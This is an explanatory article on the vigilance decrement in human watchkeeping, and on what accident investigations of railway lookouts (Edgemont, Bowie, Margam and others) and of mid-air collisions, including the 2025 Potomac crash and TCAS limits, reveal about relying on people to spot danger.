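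People may also miss a target because they are looking away, daydreaming or dozing. Such lapses reduce both detections and false alarms, so they are easily mistaken for a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. Researchers can identify lapses by varying how obvious the targets are. Someone who has become stricter or less sensitive should still report an unmistakable target, but someone who is not watching will miss it. The first experiment to use this method on the decrement found that people became stricter and less sensitive, and lapsed more. Other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that only lapses and a stricter criterion have held up as predictors in the later studies.

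For a railway lookout, lapses are probably the greater danger. A train with its headlights on is rarely faint once in view, and it stays in view, whereas a double jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment. People detect longer signals more easily, up to about four seconds, and in 1971 Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline during a watch when signals remain present. A tired lookout will therefore usually see the train eventually. But reaction times also lengthen during a watch, and every second the lookout takes to notice the train is lost from the 15-second margin. For a pilot looking for a distant aircraft, loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses could all matter.

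### Why does watching become harder?

Some psychologists think that watching uses up limited mental resources and leaves people no time to replenish them. This explains why harder tasks often produce a steeper decline and why lack of sleep makes it worse. Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain this way, because a short message should not have replenished those resources.

Others think the problem is having too little to do. A monotonous task bores people, and their minds wander. People report more off-task thoughts as an experiment goes on, and sometimes do better when researchers make the task more varied or add a second task. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, note that supervising an automated train can bring on fatigue from monotony and underload.

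The two camps have disagreed about how to interpret results from people who describe themselves as absent-minded. Robertson's group, which favoured the boredom theory, designed a task in which people press a key for every digit except one. Absent-minded people made more errors on it, which the group took as evidence that people do such tasks mindlessly. Grier et al. (2003) pointed to an earlier experiment with a traditional watching task, in which absent-minded people detected as many signals as everyone else but rated the task as more mentally demanding. They seemed to be working harder to keep up, which is difficult to explain if watching is mindless. The key-pressing task may also measure something different, because people who press for nearly every digit get into the habit of pressing.

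Evidence on how difficult a watch should be is just as divided. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though people still missed many signals. A more recent experiment found a clear decline when the mental load was low or high but none when it was moderate. That result would reconcile the two theories, but other researchers have not always been able to repeat it.

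In newer theories, the supply of mental resources stays constant, but the way people use it changes. In the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually become less able to keep it on the task. In the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously keep weighing the value of carrying on against the value of doing something else, and watching for something that almost never happens offers little reward for the effort. This would explain why the phone call helped and why rewards improve performance, although the one experiment on rewards that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found only a brief improvement.

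In a third version, people weigh whether effort is worthwhile, and they also face a real shortage of energy. Brain cells run on glucose, and the cells around them store a reserve as glycogen. The brain may draw on this reserve only when the task seems worth it, so a tired watcher could recover briefly if given a good reason and then fade again. Hemmerich and colleagues think the idea needs much more evidence.

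Researchers have also found the decline in rats and jumping spiders, which suggests that boredom among human volunteers cannot be its only cause. Stimulants such as caffeine reversed it in the rats and reduced it in the spiders. Dolphins, however, can keep detecting sounds for at least 120 hours without a break, probably because they sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that several causes operate at once. If so, the American rule that a lookout must have no other duty removes distractions, but it also removes most of what might keep a bored person alert.

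### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, meaning caused by the treatment itself. He argues that it appears because experimenters force people to keep watch, and that it may have little bearing on life outside the laboratory. The volunteers did not choose the task and lose nothing if they fail. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, note that many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding, while office workers may be busy and under stress, and that researchers still need to test whether the results carry over.

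One study supports Hancock by finding that mammogram readers did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer as they worked. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes may explain this. But they also cite studies in which drivers of partly automated cars became worse at noticing critical events over time, and others that found a decline in surveillance and military monitoring. They conclude that the decline occurs outside the laboratory, but that experiments should be more realistic.

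The result for mammogram readers is compatible with Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's finding that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Someone whose detection rate doesn't fall during a session can still miss a large share of rare targets throughout it, and checking only for a decline would not reveal this.

Laboratory tasks can also make people look better than they would be at work. Researchers need some false alarms to calculate sensitivity, so they design tasks that encourage false alarms or ask people to rate their confidence after every trial. Klein and Feltmate warn that these methods make the measurements more reliable but the task less like a real watch. Targets are also often far more common in the laboratory than on a real watch. Mackworth's volunteers saw about 24 double jumps an hour, whereas a private pilot might fly for years without meeting another aircraft on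 a collision course. Similarly, a review by Montañez and colleagues concluded that people are more susceptible to phishing and other attacks that trick them into helping a hacker when those attacks are less frequent.

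## What have investigations found where track workers relied on lookouts?

Investigators in Britain and the United States have found few deaths in which a lookout watched an empty line for hours and then failed to notice a train, though the laboratory research would lead one to expect them. More often the lookout was doing another job, was relying on someone else, or had gone elsewhere. In one case a worker died even though the lookout gave the warning.

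### Edgemont and Queens Village

On 17 January 2017, three workers for the freight railroad BNSF were clearing snow and ice from a set of points at Edgemont, South Dakota. The crew's truck driver was also its lookout. He filled in a safety form at 10:03, and about six minutes later a coal train travelling at 35 mph killed him and the foreman.

The lookout had written on the form that the gang needed to see 770 feet along the track. A train at 35 mph covers that in 15 seconds, which allowed for the safety margin but not for the time to shout a warning and get clear. NTSB's *BNSF Railway Roadway Worker Fatalities, Edgemont, South Dakota* (2018) puts the required sight distance at about 1,280 feet and the actual distance at about 620, which gave the gang 12 seconds. Even 1,280 feet looks too short, because the lookout had named their truck as the place of safety, and it was 191 feet away, more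 than half a minute's walk.

A longer view might not have saved them, because the lookout was clearing snow too. The locomotive's camera recorded him between the rails with a long-handled tool in both hands. BNSF had given him no horn, whistle or flag, so he planned to shout warnings, although the foreman was using a snow blower and another train was passing on the next track. The surviving worker heard neither the horn nor the bell of the train that struck the others. The NTSB thought the lack of equipment had probably made it easier for the lookout to drift into other work, since holding a flag or horn helps keep a person's mind on the task.

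BNSF had tested the lookout and the foreman 24 times each during the previous year, and both had passed every test, but none of the tests covered spotting trains.

On 10 June 2017, four Long Island Rail Road workers were inspecting and repairing a track at Queens Village, New York, while a fifth acted as lookout. When the lookout saw a train coming on another track, he sounded his horn, shouted, and raised a disc to signal the driver to sound the train's horn, which the driver did. Three of the workers stayed where they were, but the foreman stepped into the path of the train, which was travelling at about 78 mph.

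NTSB found that the probable cause was the railroad's decision to protect the workers with a lookout on tracks that were still in use. FRA instead blamed the workers, who had neither moved to a place of safety agreed in advance nor discussed one. The investigators had also noticed this problem, and NTSB's *Train Approach Warning and Predetermined Place of Safety* (2018) had criticised an improper practice at the railroad while the investigation was still under way. The two bodies largely agreed about what had happened, but disagreed about whether to enforce the rules better or stop relying on lookouts.

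### Bowie: three lookouts and two trains

The accident at Bowie, Maryland, on 24 April 2018 is harder to blame on careless workers. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had closed the middle of three tracks for repairs and left the outer two open, with trains running at up to 125 mph on one and 105 mph on the other. Three lookouts stood along the line. When a commuter train approached from the north, the lookouts blew their horns and raised their discs, and the track machine operators sounded their horns too.

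As the last cars of the commuter train passed the gang, an Amtrak train came from the south at 99 mph on the other open track. The middle lookout noticed it late because horns were still sounding for the first train and he had heard no separate warning for the second. He sounded his own horn but could not get the attention of the lookout beside the welders. The Amtrak train killed that lookout, who was standing on the ends of the sleepers, facing the gang and the commuter train.

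NTSB's *Amtrak Roadway Worker Fatality, Bowie, Maryland* (2021) found that the lookout was trained, rested and sober, was not using a phone, and had passed 11 unannounced safety tests. The driver had sounded five warnings over half a minute, but the lookout was wearing a hood under his hard hat, which would have made it harder to hear. He had probably stood on the sleepers because the stones beside the track were steep and loose, and because he could see 4,770 feet to the north from there, compared with 3,445 feet from the bottom of the slope. The other two were responsible for spotting trains from the south.

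Amtrak's 16-page safety plan listed "on-track protection" as a hazard, and its remedy was to follow the rules for protecting track workers. The plan called the area a "hot spot", a term for places where lookouts need extra help, but Amtrak had dropped the term from its training in 2014. The worker in charge could have asked for an 80 mph speed limit beside the machinery, but no such limit was in force. He told investigators that the dispatcher would not have closed the other tracks during rush hour. The line had equipment that could enforce a closure or a speed limit, but only if the dispatcher had entered one.

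### The recommendation to stop, and the answers to it

A committee of FRA, railroad and union representatives counted 55 deaths of American track workers between 1997 and February 2017. Lookouts were the chosen protection in 13 of the fatal accidents. Those 13 accidents killed 16 people, and all but one happened where there was more than one track. We can't tell from these figures how often the method fails without knowing how many hours crews worked under lookouts. The count also ends before the accidents at Queens Village and Bowie.

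NTSB's *Long Island Rail Road Roadway Worker Fatality, Queens Village, New York* (2020) led to a recommendation that FRA define when the risks of lookout warning are unacceptable and prohibit it in those circumstances. FRA rejected the recommendation in April 2021. After Bowie, NTSB called lookout warning "a weak system of on-track safety" and made a simpler recommendation, that FRA prohibit it during planned maintenance and inspection on controlled track, where trains move only with a dispatcher's or control operator's permission. It also recommended that Amtrak and the largest freight railroads stop using it there without waiting for a new rule. In *Letter to DOT Secretary* (2021), NTSB's chair wrote to the minister responsible for FRA about the regulator's "past, and ongoing, mistake".

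FRA has chosen to improve the method instead. According to its *2022 Actions to Implement Unmet Statutory Mandates and Address Open Recommendations* (2023), it reviewed railroads' safety programmes and required any that did not explain how a lookout would give a warning to do so. In 2022 it asked an advisory committee how new technology or procedures might improve lookout warning. Railroads have also made changes. BNSF produced a step-by-step guide for lookouts, and Amtrak lowered the speed limit from 80 to 60 mph for trains passing track gangs protected by lookouts.

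Amtrak told the investigators that a train travelling at 60 mph would arrive at least 15 seconds after coming into view. The rule's 15 seconds start only once everyone is clear, so this is the same mistake as on the Edgemont form. The NTSB replied that Amtrak seemed to have left out the time people need to notice a train and walk clear.

As of July 2026, NTSB's *Improve Rail Worker Safety* still listed as open the request to define unacceptable risks, the request for a ban, and the request to the railroads. On 23 February 2026, another worker was killed near Lancaster, Pennsylvania. An Amtrak foreman was clearing snow from points with a petrol-powered leaf blower while a designated lookout kept watch. The driver of an approaching train saw someone on the track, sounded the horn and braked, and about three seconds later the train struck the foreman at about 87 mph. NTSB's *Amtrak Employee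 Fatality* (2026) gives these facts as preliminary, and the investigators had not determined the cause when they published them in March. Three days after the accident, FRA's *Safety Bulletin 2026-02* (2026) reminded railroads and workers to follow the existing rules.

The proposed ban might not have covered the work at Lancaster or Edgemont, because it applies to planned maintenance, and a railroad could argue that clearing snow after a storm is unplanned. The earlier recommendation is not limited to planned maintenance, but FRA would first have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

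### Margam, 3 July 2019

The accident at Margam, in South Wales, did more than any other in Britain to discredit lookout working. A passenger train killed two track workers and narrowly missed a third. They belonged to a group of six with about 185 years of railway experience between them, and the least experienced had about 15 years.

RAIB's *Track workers struck by a train at Margam, Neath Port Talbot* (2020) traces how the group lost its protection over the morning. The planner had arranged to close the line between 12:30 and 15:30, but the plan also allowed work under lookouts during those hours. Network Rail had given planners no written guidance on the software option that allowed this. A supervisor authorised the plan, and a team leader who would be working elsewhere that day verified it.

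The group reached the site at about 08:10, more than four hours before the line was due to close. The controller of site safety, whose job was to protect the others from trains, had already noticed that the plan did not cover the morning and handed it back. On site, the acting team leader returned it to him and told him they would work under lookouts. The controller did not repeat his concern. He filled in the forms while the group had breakfast, and signed the one confirming that the work was complete.

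He then correctly worked out that one lookout would not see trains early enough, and also named a distant lookout. Both lookouts signed. According to a witness whose account RAIB could not corroborate, the acting team leader then decided that the distant lookout was unnecessary, and the controller did not object.

From about 08:50 the six worked in two groups, about 100 metres apart, and shared the remaining lookout. After a break at about 09:30 they split again into two groups of three. The lookout and the controller went with the group walking towards Port Talbot. The other three went back to the points, where trains were still running at up to 90 mph, with no one acting as lookout. One of them had signed on as the distant lookout.

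The three workers were loosening, lubricating and retightening bolts with a powered wrench, and all were almost certainly wearing ear defenders. Network Rail's procedure for this work did not include lubrication, and RAIB concluded that the task was unnecessary, though the workers did not know that.

The train came into view 662 metres away, at about 70 mph. The driver sounded the horn, sounded it again about five seconds later, and applied the emergency brake about nine seconds before the impact. Sound measurements showed that the three workers on the line could not have heard the horn. They noticed the train less than a second before it reached them at about 50 mph. The train killed the acting team leader and the worker who should have been the distant lookout. The other three were walking back along the next track and were surprised to see their colleagues on the line with a train so close.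 The site lookout blew his horn as the train passed him.

Another gang from the same depot was working on a closed line about a mile and a half away, visible in the distance along the straight track. The gang had the track from 08:51 to 09:19 and again from 09:44. The depot could obtain closures that morning, but the group at the points did not have one.

### A missed train and a lapsed arrangement

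A lookout can miss a train while watching for it, as the radar operators missed submarines. The lookout arrangement can also lapse, so that nobody is watching or a warning would not reach the people who need it. The accidents are split unevenly between these two kinds of failure. The table below lists them, along with the near miss at Hest Bank.

| Event | Who was watching | What failed |
|---|---|---|
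| Hest Bank, 2014 (near miss) | One dedicated lookout | He saw the train but gave no warning |
| Edgemont, 2017 | A lookout who was also clearing snow | The view was too short, and he was working |
| Queens Village, 2017 | One dedicated lookout | He gave a warning, but the foreman stepped in front of the train |
| Bowie, 2018 | Three lookouts | Noise and another train hid the warning from one of them |
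| Margam, 2019 | One lookout, with the other half of the group | Nobody was watching for the three at the points |

Investigators did not find in any of these cases that a lookout with a clear view and no distractions had failed to see a train. Such failures may not be rare, because nobody investigates a near miss in which a driver's horn or a worker's glance may have prevented an accident. Laboratory research supports breaks and better training for lookouts, but these would not have helped the three workers at Margam.

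A gang is also in more danger while its lookout arrangement has lapsed than when a lookout is watching but sometimes misses a train. A lookout who has missed one train will probably see the next, whereas a gang with no lookout remains exposed until somebody notices. As an invented example, suppose trains pass every ten minutes and a careful lookout misses one in a thousand. In a six-hour shift the gang will meet 36 trains, so it will meet one without a warning about every 28 shifts. If the lookout wanders off for half an hour, the gang will meet three trains without a warning, as many as it would meet in about 83 shifts with the lookout watching.

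A supervisor cannot see a lookout's attention slip for a moment, but anyone can see that the lookout is 170 metres away with another group. At Margam nobody spoke up, which RAIB thought was probably because of relationships within the group. At Edgemont, federal rules gave every worker an absolute right to refuse to go on the track until a safety concern was settled, but nobody used it.

FRA is therefore right that obeying the rules would have prevented several of these deaths, but its own audits suggest that getting people to obey them is hard. In 1,895 unannounced visits to track gangs in 2008, its inspectors found three times as many safety-critical faults as in normal inspections. Missing or incomplete briefings were common. If people often break a method's rules in ordinary use, those lapses count toward the method's failure rate.

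### Why Network Rail had not changed

RAIB also asked why Network Rail had made so little progress before Margam. It identified four underlying factors:

1. Over many years, Network Rail had not adequately dealt with protecting track workers from trains, and its maintenance organisation had not properly put into practice major changes to the safety standard.
2. It had concentrated on technology and new planning processes, without taking enough account of how people and organisations behave on site.
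3. Its checks did not reveal how widely staff were breaking procedures, and did not prompt managers to act.
4. It had recognised that it needed to do more, but this had not led to substantial change before the accident.

The second factor helps to explain why paperwork gave so little protection. Network Rail's revised standard of 2017 introduced a "person in charge" to help plan the work and then supervise it on site. At Margam, the supervisor gave the plan to a team leader he expected to fill this role. That team leader was going to the other site, so he passed the plan to the acting team leader, who passed it to the controller. Everyone who signed the plan was supposed to know the work and be accountable for it.

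In a statement with RAIB's *Track workers struck by a train at Margam* (2020), Simon French, the chief inspector, said that 44 investigations over 14 years had raised the same issues. He thought the most obvious need was to plan work so that trains and workers came close together less often. RAIB made 11 recommendations, nine of them to Network Rail alone, about planning, supervision, incident reporting and the information that reached senior managers. None asked for an outright ban on lookouts. One asked the railway and the government to look for a better balance between running trains and giving maintenance staff access to the track.

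### Working without lookouts

Network Rail has since ended unassisted lookout working where trains run faster than 25 mph, which rules out the method the group at Margam was supposed to be using.

Closing the line gives gangs less time to work on the track. The gang near Margam that worked on a closed line had it for 28 minutes, waited 25 minutes, and then got it back. The group at the points would have waited more than four hours for its planned closure. Closures also make some work less convenient. Staff often tightened the bolts on points while the line was open because they needed to watch how the track moved under a train. They can still watch from beside the line, but must then arrange a closure before making an adjustment. On a busy railway, a short closure may end before the gang has finished, and the gang must speak to the signaller again for each return visit.

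People can misunderstand the limits of a line blockage in those conversations, and workers at Bookham Tunnel and Chiltern Green came close to being struck after such misunderstandings. A group that unknowingly works outside the limits is on an open line with nobody watching for trains, because it believes that none will come. A closure can also fail to carry over from one shift to the next. At Chester, Pennsylvania, in 2016, an Amtrak train struck a digger and killed two workers. The day shift foreman had not held the required briefing, which the NTSB concluded would probably have exposed the missing protection on that track.

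One remedy is a safeguard that does not depend on the conversation. The Chester gang could have used shunting devices, which make the signalling system treat a track as occupied, but Amtrak had not provided any.

### How much do the figures show?

Ending lookout working must reduce deaths among people relying on a lookout, because few people now rely on one. The change should be judged by whether fewer track workers are killed or nearly killed overall for the same amount of work, and simple before-and-after figures don't show that reliably.

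Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether replacing lookouts has made track work safer. Britain went nearly five years without a track worker's death before November 2018, while gangs were still using lookouts, so a few such years after the change would not prove much. In the United States, thirteen fatal accidents happened under lookout warning in about 20 years, or roughly one every 18 months. If the country banned lookout warning and a hidden flaw in the replacement kept the rate the same, there would still be a 5% chance of no fatal accidents for more than four and a half years.

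Reforms also tend to follow bad years, and bad years are often followed by better ones even without reform. Network Rail made its main changes after a cluster of deaths. The pandemic reduced train services from March 2020, while Network Rail was also changing its planning and supervision.

NTSB ran into this problem when it credited FRA's unannounced audits of 2008 with saving lives. Trains and other track vehicles killed the following numbers of American track workers:

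| 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

At the average rate of 2.6 deaths a year, if deaths occurred independently, the chance of a year with none would be about 7%, and the chance of none in two particular consecutive years about 0.5%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of deaths in 2010 and 2011. But the audits ended in December 2008 and five workers died the following year, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the audits were responsible. The later rise in deaths fits NTSB's account better, since unannounced inspections had become less frequent by then.

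Near misses are more common than deaths, so they could show a change sooner, but the count depends on people reporting them. RAIB had asked Network Rail to improve its reporting culture, and if that worked, reported near misses could rise while the track became safer. There were five near misses in one month of 2025, compared with an average of about six a month in 2015, when RAIB identified 71 incidents. However, the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, and people are more likely to draw attention to an unusually bad month.

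A fairer test would be to compare near misses per hour of work on each route. The Scotland route had already barred lookout-only working before Margam, so it had less to change than the others. If near misses fell much more sharply elsewhere than in Scotland, ending lookout working would be the most likely reason. If they fell equally everywhere, fewer trains or better planning would be more plausible explanations. A track worker died in Hertfordshire in March 2026, but whether the death counts against the new arrangements depends on how the line was protected and what the worker was doing there.

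## What have investigations found where pilots relied on seeing other aircraft?

Investigators of mid-air collisions have often found that people with a clear view failed to see the danger, or believed they were watching it when they were not. Railway investigators seldom found this. Airliners now carry equipment that warns their crews of nearby aircraft. Three collisions over thirty years led the United States to require it.

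### Three collisions and a rule

On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The TWA crew had asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and controllers had refused because the United aircraft was using that height. But they let the crew fly 1,000 feet above the clouds under visual rules, which brought the aircraft to 21,000 feet anyway. From then on, each crew was responsible for seeing the other. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both expected to cross the same line on the map at the same minute and height, but he had no duty to warn aircraft outside controlled airspace.

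The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated American air accidents, concluded that the pilots did not see each other's aircraft in time. It could not establish why, but suggested cloud, the view from the cockpits, other duties and the limits of eyesight as possible reasons. In 1958 Congress created the agency that is now the FAA to run the country's airspace.

On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet was descending towards San Diego in clear weather when controllers told its crew about a small Cessna ahead. The crew reported seeing it, and the controller told them to keep clear of it by eye. They then lost sight of it. The captain seems to have radioed that he thought the Cessna had passed, but the controller understood him to say it was passing. The crew asked one another whether they were clear of it, and nobody was sure.

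A computer warned approach controllers of a conflict about 20 seconds before impact, but they did not turn either aircraft away, because the jet's crew had said they could see the Cessna. The collision killed 144 people, seven of them on the ground. The NTSB blamed the crew for not making clear that they had lost sight of the Cessna. It also criticised procedures that let controllers make pilots responsible for separation when controllers could have used radar to keep the aircraft apart.

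On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a Piper light aircraft collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. The Piper had strayed into airspace that pilots need a controller's permission to enter, and the controller had not noticed it. Neither aircraft took evasive action. This time the NTSB found that the main cause was the limits of the air traffic control system, and that the limits of see-and-avoid contributed.

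According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), between 1967 and 1987 the agency sent the FAA 116 recommendations on preventing mid-air collisions, 11 of which called for an onboard collision-avoidance system. In 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require one, and the FAA issued its rule for large airliners in January 1989.

### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with an identity and usually an altitude. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, then uses how fast that distance is shrinking to estimate how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest.

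When few seconds remain before a possible collision, the collision avoidance system issues a traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol on a cockpit display changes shape and colour. The crew should look for the aircraft, but their airline's rules may forbid them to manoeuvre on the advisory alone.

If the danger continues, TCAS II, the version on large airliners, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS never issues instructions to turn, because it measures the other aircraft's direction too crudely.

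TCAS is a warning system, since a pilot still has to respond. But a traffic advisory helps only a pilot who then finds the other aircraft, whereas a pilot can obey a resolution advisory without seeing anything. What TCAS II can do also depends on the equipment in the other aircraft:

| The other aircraft has | TCAS II can give |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing |
| A transponder that does not report altitude | A traffic advisory only |
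| A transponder that reports altitude | A traffic advisory and an instruction |
| TCAS II as well | A traffic advisory and coordinated instructions |

The Piper at Cerritos had a transponder that did not report altitude, so TCAS could have warned the DC-9's crew but could not have instructed them to climb or descend. The FAA also began to require altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports.

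Safety studies have generally estimated that TCAS II would prevent between two-thirds and four-fifths of mid-air collisions. These estimates come from computer models of encounters, because real collisions are too rare to measure the effect directly. They depend on how reliably pilots follow the system's instructions. Some of the remaining risk comes from TCAS itself, which can direct two aircraft towards each other if one reports the wrong altitude or manoeuvres unexpectedly.

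A successor, ACAS X, weighs how likely each threat is and also uses the positions that aircraft broadcast. In FAA studies, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by a further 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts. No airline was using it when the NTSB reported in January 2026.

### Over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a published route, carrying an instructor, a crew chief and a pilot taking her annual test in night vision goggles. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people.

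The tower controller asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33 to make room for departures. Aircraft approach runway 1 from the south, but those landing on runway 33 come in from the southeast and cross the helicopter route. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals used runway 33, and some Army pilots had never encountered one there.

The controller was using visual separation to keep the helicopter and the jet apart. In visual separation, either a controller watches both aircraft and directs them, or a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The pilot's version is see-and-avoid with a controller's approval, and it has no minimum distance. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

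| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller told the helicopter about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation |
| 26 | A conflict alert began in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight |
| 19 | The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but most of the message did not get through |
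| 15 | The instructor said he had an aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation |
| 6 | The instructor told the pilot to come left |
| 1 | The jet's crew pulled up sharply |

### One light among five

At the time of the first call, five airliners were approaching from the south, about 3, 7.5, 11, 15 and 20 miles from the helicopter. The jet was the second closest. Night vision goggles help pilots see cranes and terrain by amplifying faint light, but they showed each airliner as a point of light in a tight cluster near the horizon, and the brightest light was not necessarily the nearest. NTSB investigators looked through similar goggles from a nearby rooftop and struggled to tell which approaching aircraft was closest to the bridge that the controller had used as a landmark.

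The instructor answered almost at once. The NTSB concluded that he had not identified the jet and had probably picked the wrong light. The evidence for this is fairly strong, although he could not be asked. He never pointed the jet out to the pilot, although the crew had discussed other nearby objects throughout the flight. He also told her to come left, saying, "I think that's why he's asking." Turning left would have taken the helicopter away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left.

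The crew had also missed part of the controller's first message. The controller said that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but they did not hear that word because of poor reception. They did hear "runway three three", and the instructor could have worked out from this that the jet would cross their path if he had stopped to think about it. But in the 47 seconds before the call, he had reported their position, corrected the pilot's height, coached her on the controls and pointed out a crane.

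Twenty seconds before impact, the controller asked the helicopter pilot whether he could see the jet. This was another chance to discover the mistake, but the pilot could see several aircraft, and the controller didn't say where to look. If the controller had said "ten o'clock", the pilot would have known to look left. By then the jet was outside the goggles' 40-degree field of view for anyone looking straight ahead, and because it was on a collision course, it barely moved against the city lights. One of the helicopter pilots then pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words telling them to pass behind the jet.

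An Army instructor who was not on the flight told investigators that he had sometimes asked for visual separation 15 to 20 seconds before he could see the traffic, because the tower might otherwise make him wait. He was sure that the aircraft in those cases were no threat. But a pilot who makes such a call is telling the controller that he can see the traffic when he can't, and the controller then stops keeping the two aircraft apart.

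The helicopter was also above its route's 200-foot ceiling when the aircraft collided at 278 feet. The crew probably didn't know, because tests on similar helicopters suggest that their altimeters were reading about 100 feet low, which was within the permitted errors. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened and found that 260 had broken a height limit at some point.

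### Nineteen seconds in the jet

When the TCAS alert sounded, the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots, which left 19 seconds before they met. If recognising and avoiding a threat takes 12.5 seconds, the jet's crew had about six seconds to find the helicopter. It was lost among the lights of Washington for nine seconds. When it then stood out against the dark river, about ten seconds remained, less than the 12.5 needed.

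The captain was turning onto the final approach at about 450 feet in gusting wind, while the first officer checked their speed and height and watched an aircraft taking off from the other runway. The recordings do not show that either pilot discussed the advisory. They could hear the controller approve visual separation for the helicopter, which may have reassured them.

In a simulator, the NTSB asked two crews from the same airline to fly the approach and look for traffic for five seconds after the advisory. One captain was too high and abandoned the landing. He and his first officer rated the workload at 7 out of 10, a level they could not tolerate. The other crew coped better. Two crews are too few to show how often pilots would manage, and the simulator did not reproduce that night's gusts.

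TCAS never gave the jet's crew a climb instruction. During descent, it stops giving avoidance instructions below about 900 feet and spoken traffic advisories below 400 feet. The limits were set because early equipment could misidentify aircraft waiting on the ground as threats and instruct a landing crew to avoid them. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limits.

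Pilots may not know these limits. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height the instructions stop, only one answered correctly. Near the ground, a crew who hear "Traffic, traffic" and nothing more could easily take the silence to mean the threat has passed.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times with each type of equipment, varying the errors in the tracking data. Letting TCAS give instructions down to 300 feet would have cut the risk of a near miss by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same limit would have cut it by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with the helicopter version of ACAS X, which was still in development, would have cut it by more than half without changing the limits in the jet.

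In these simulations a near miss meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and the pilots always obeyed an instruction within five seconds. The simulations covered only one encounter and did not measure how many other landing crews would receive needless instructions at 300 feet. The NTSB recommended studying whether lower limits would be safe before requiring them.

### The alert at 59 seconds

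Aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their satellite-based position about once a second through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. Sending the signal is called "ADS-B Out", and receiving other aircraft's signals is called "ADS-B In". American rules did not require ADS-B In.

The NTSB calculated that a display using ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, announcing traffic straight ahead, below them, three miles away and descending. A second alert would have followed at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting because its transponder was set up incorrectly, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar.

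An alert at 59 seconds would have given the crew the helicopter's direction and height before the busiest part of the approach, and time to question the controller or abandon the landing. They could have done either without seeing the helicopter, which would have remained hard to pick out from the city lights. But they might still have relied on the helicopter to avoid them, as the controller did.

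The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have displayed an alert about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. Pilots in their battalion said they did not watch the tablets at low level because flying took too much attention. The tablets could also give spoken alerts, but the crew's helmets could not receive the sound.

### A method that nearly always worked

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on warnings about the risk. It then listed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors came later.

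A former manager at the tower said the tower used pilot-applied visual separation "99% of the time" between helicopters and airliners. Another manager called the method "paramount". Normal separation would have required controllers to hold helicopters and sometimes send airliners around again, adding to the traffic and their own workload. Coast Guard pilots who used the routes also found visual separation useful.

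Years of success with visual separation made its failure harder to spot. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress in February 2026, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that the controller probably did not expect a conflict because the helicopter's instructor had said he could see the jet. The controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, and the tower frequencies carried 29 messages in the last two minutes. He recalled noticing the conflict as he scanned the traffic, and then checking that the helicopter still had the jet in sight. The conflict alert was already sounding in the tower, but he trusted the instructor's answer over the alert, as controllers had trusted the crew's report at San Diego in 1978.

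### What has changed since

The FAA first separated the traffic. In March 2025 it removed from its charts the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened, and stopped aircraft from using runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. It also cut arrivals on runway 1 in good weather from 36 an hour to 30. In November 2025 it finished an audit of helicopter charts across the country, with corrections due by the end of October 2026.

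The Army checked its transponders and told Black Hawk crews to stay 50 feet below any maximum height. By January 2026 it had not described the altimeter errors in the helicopter's manual.

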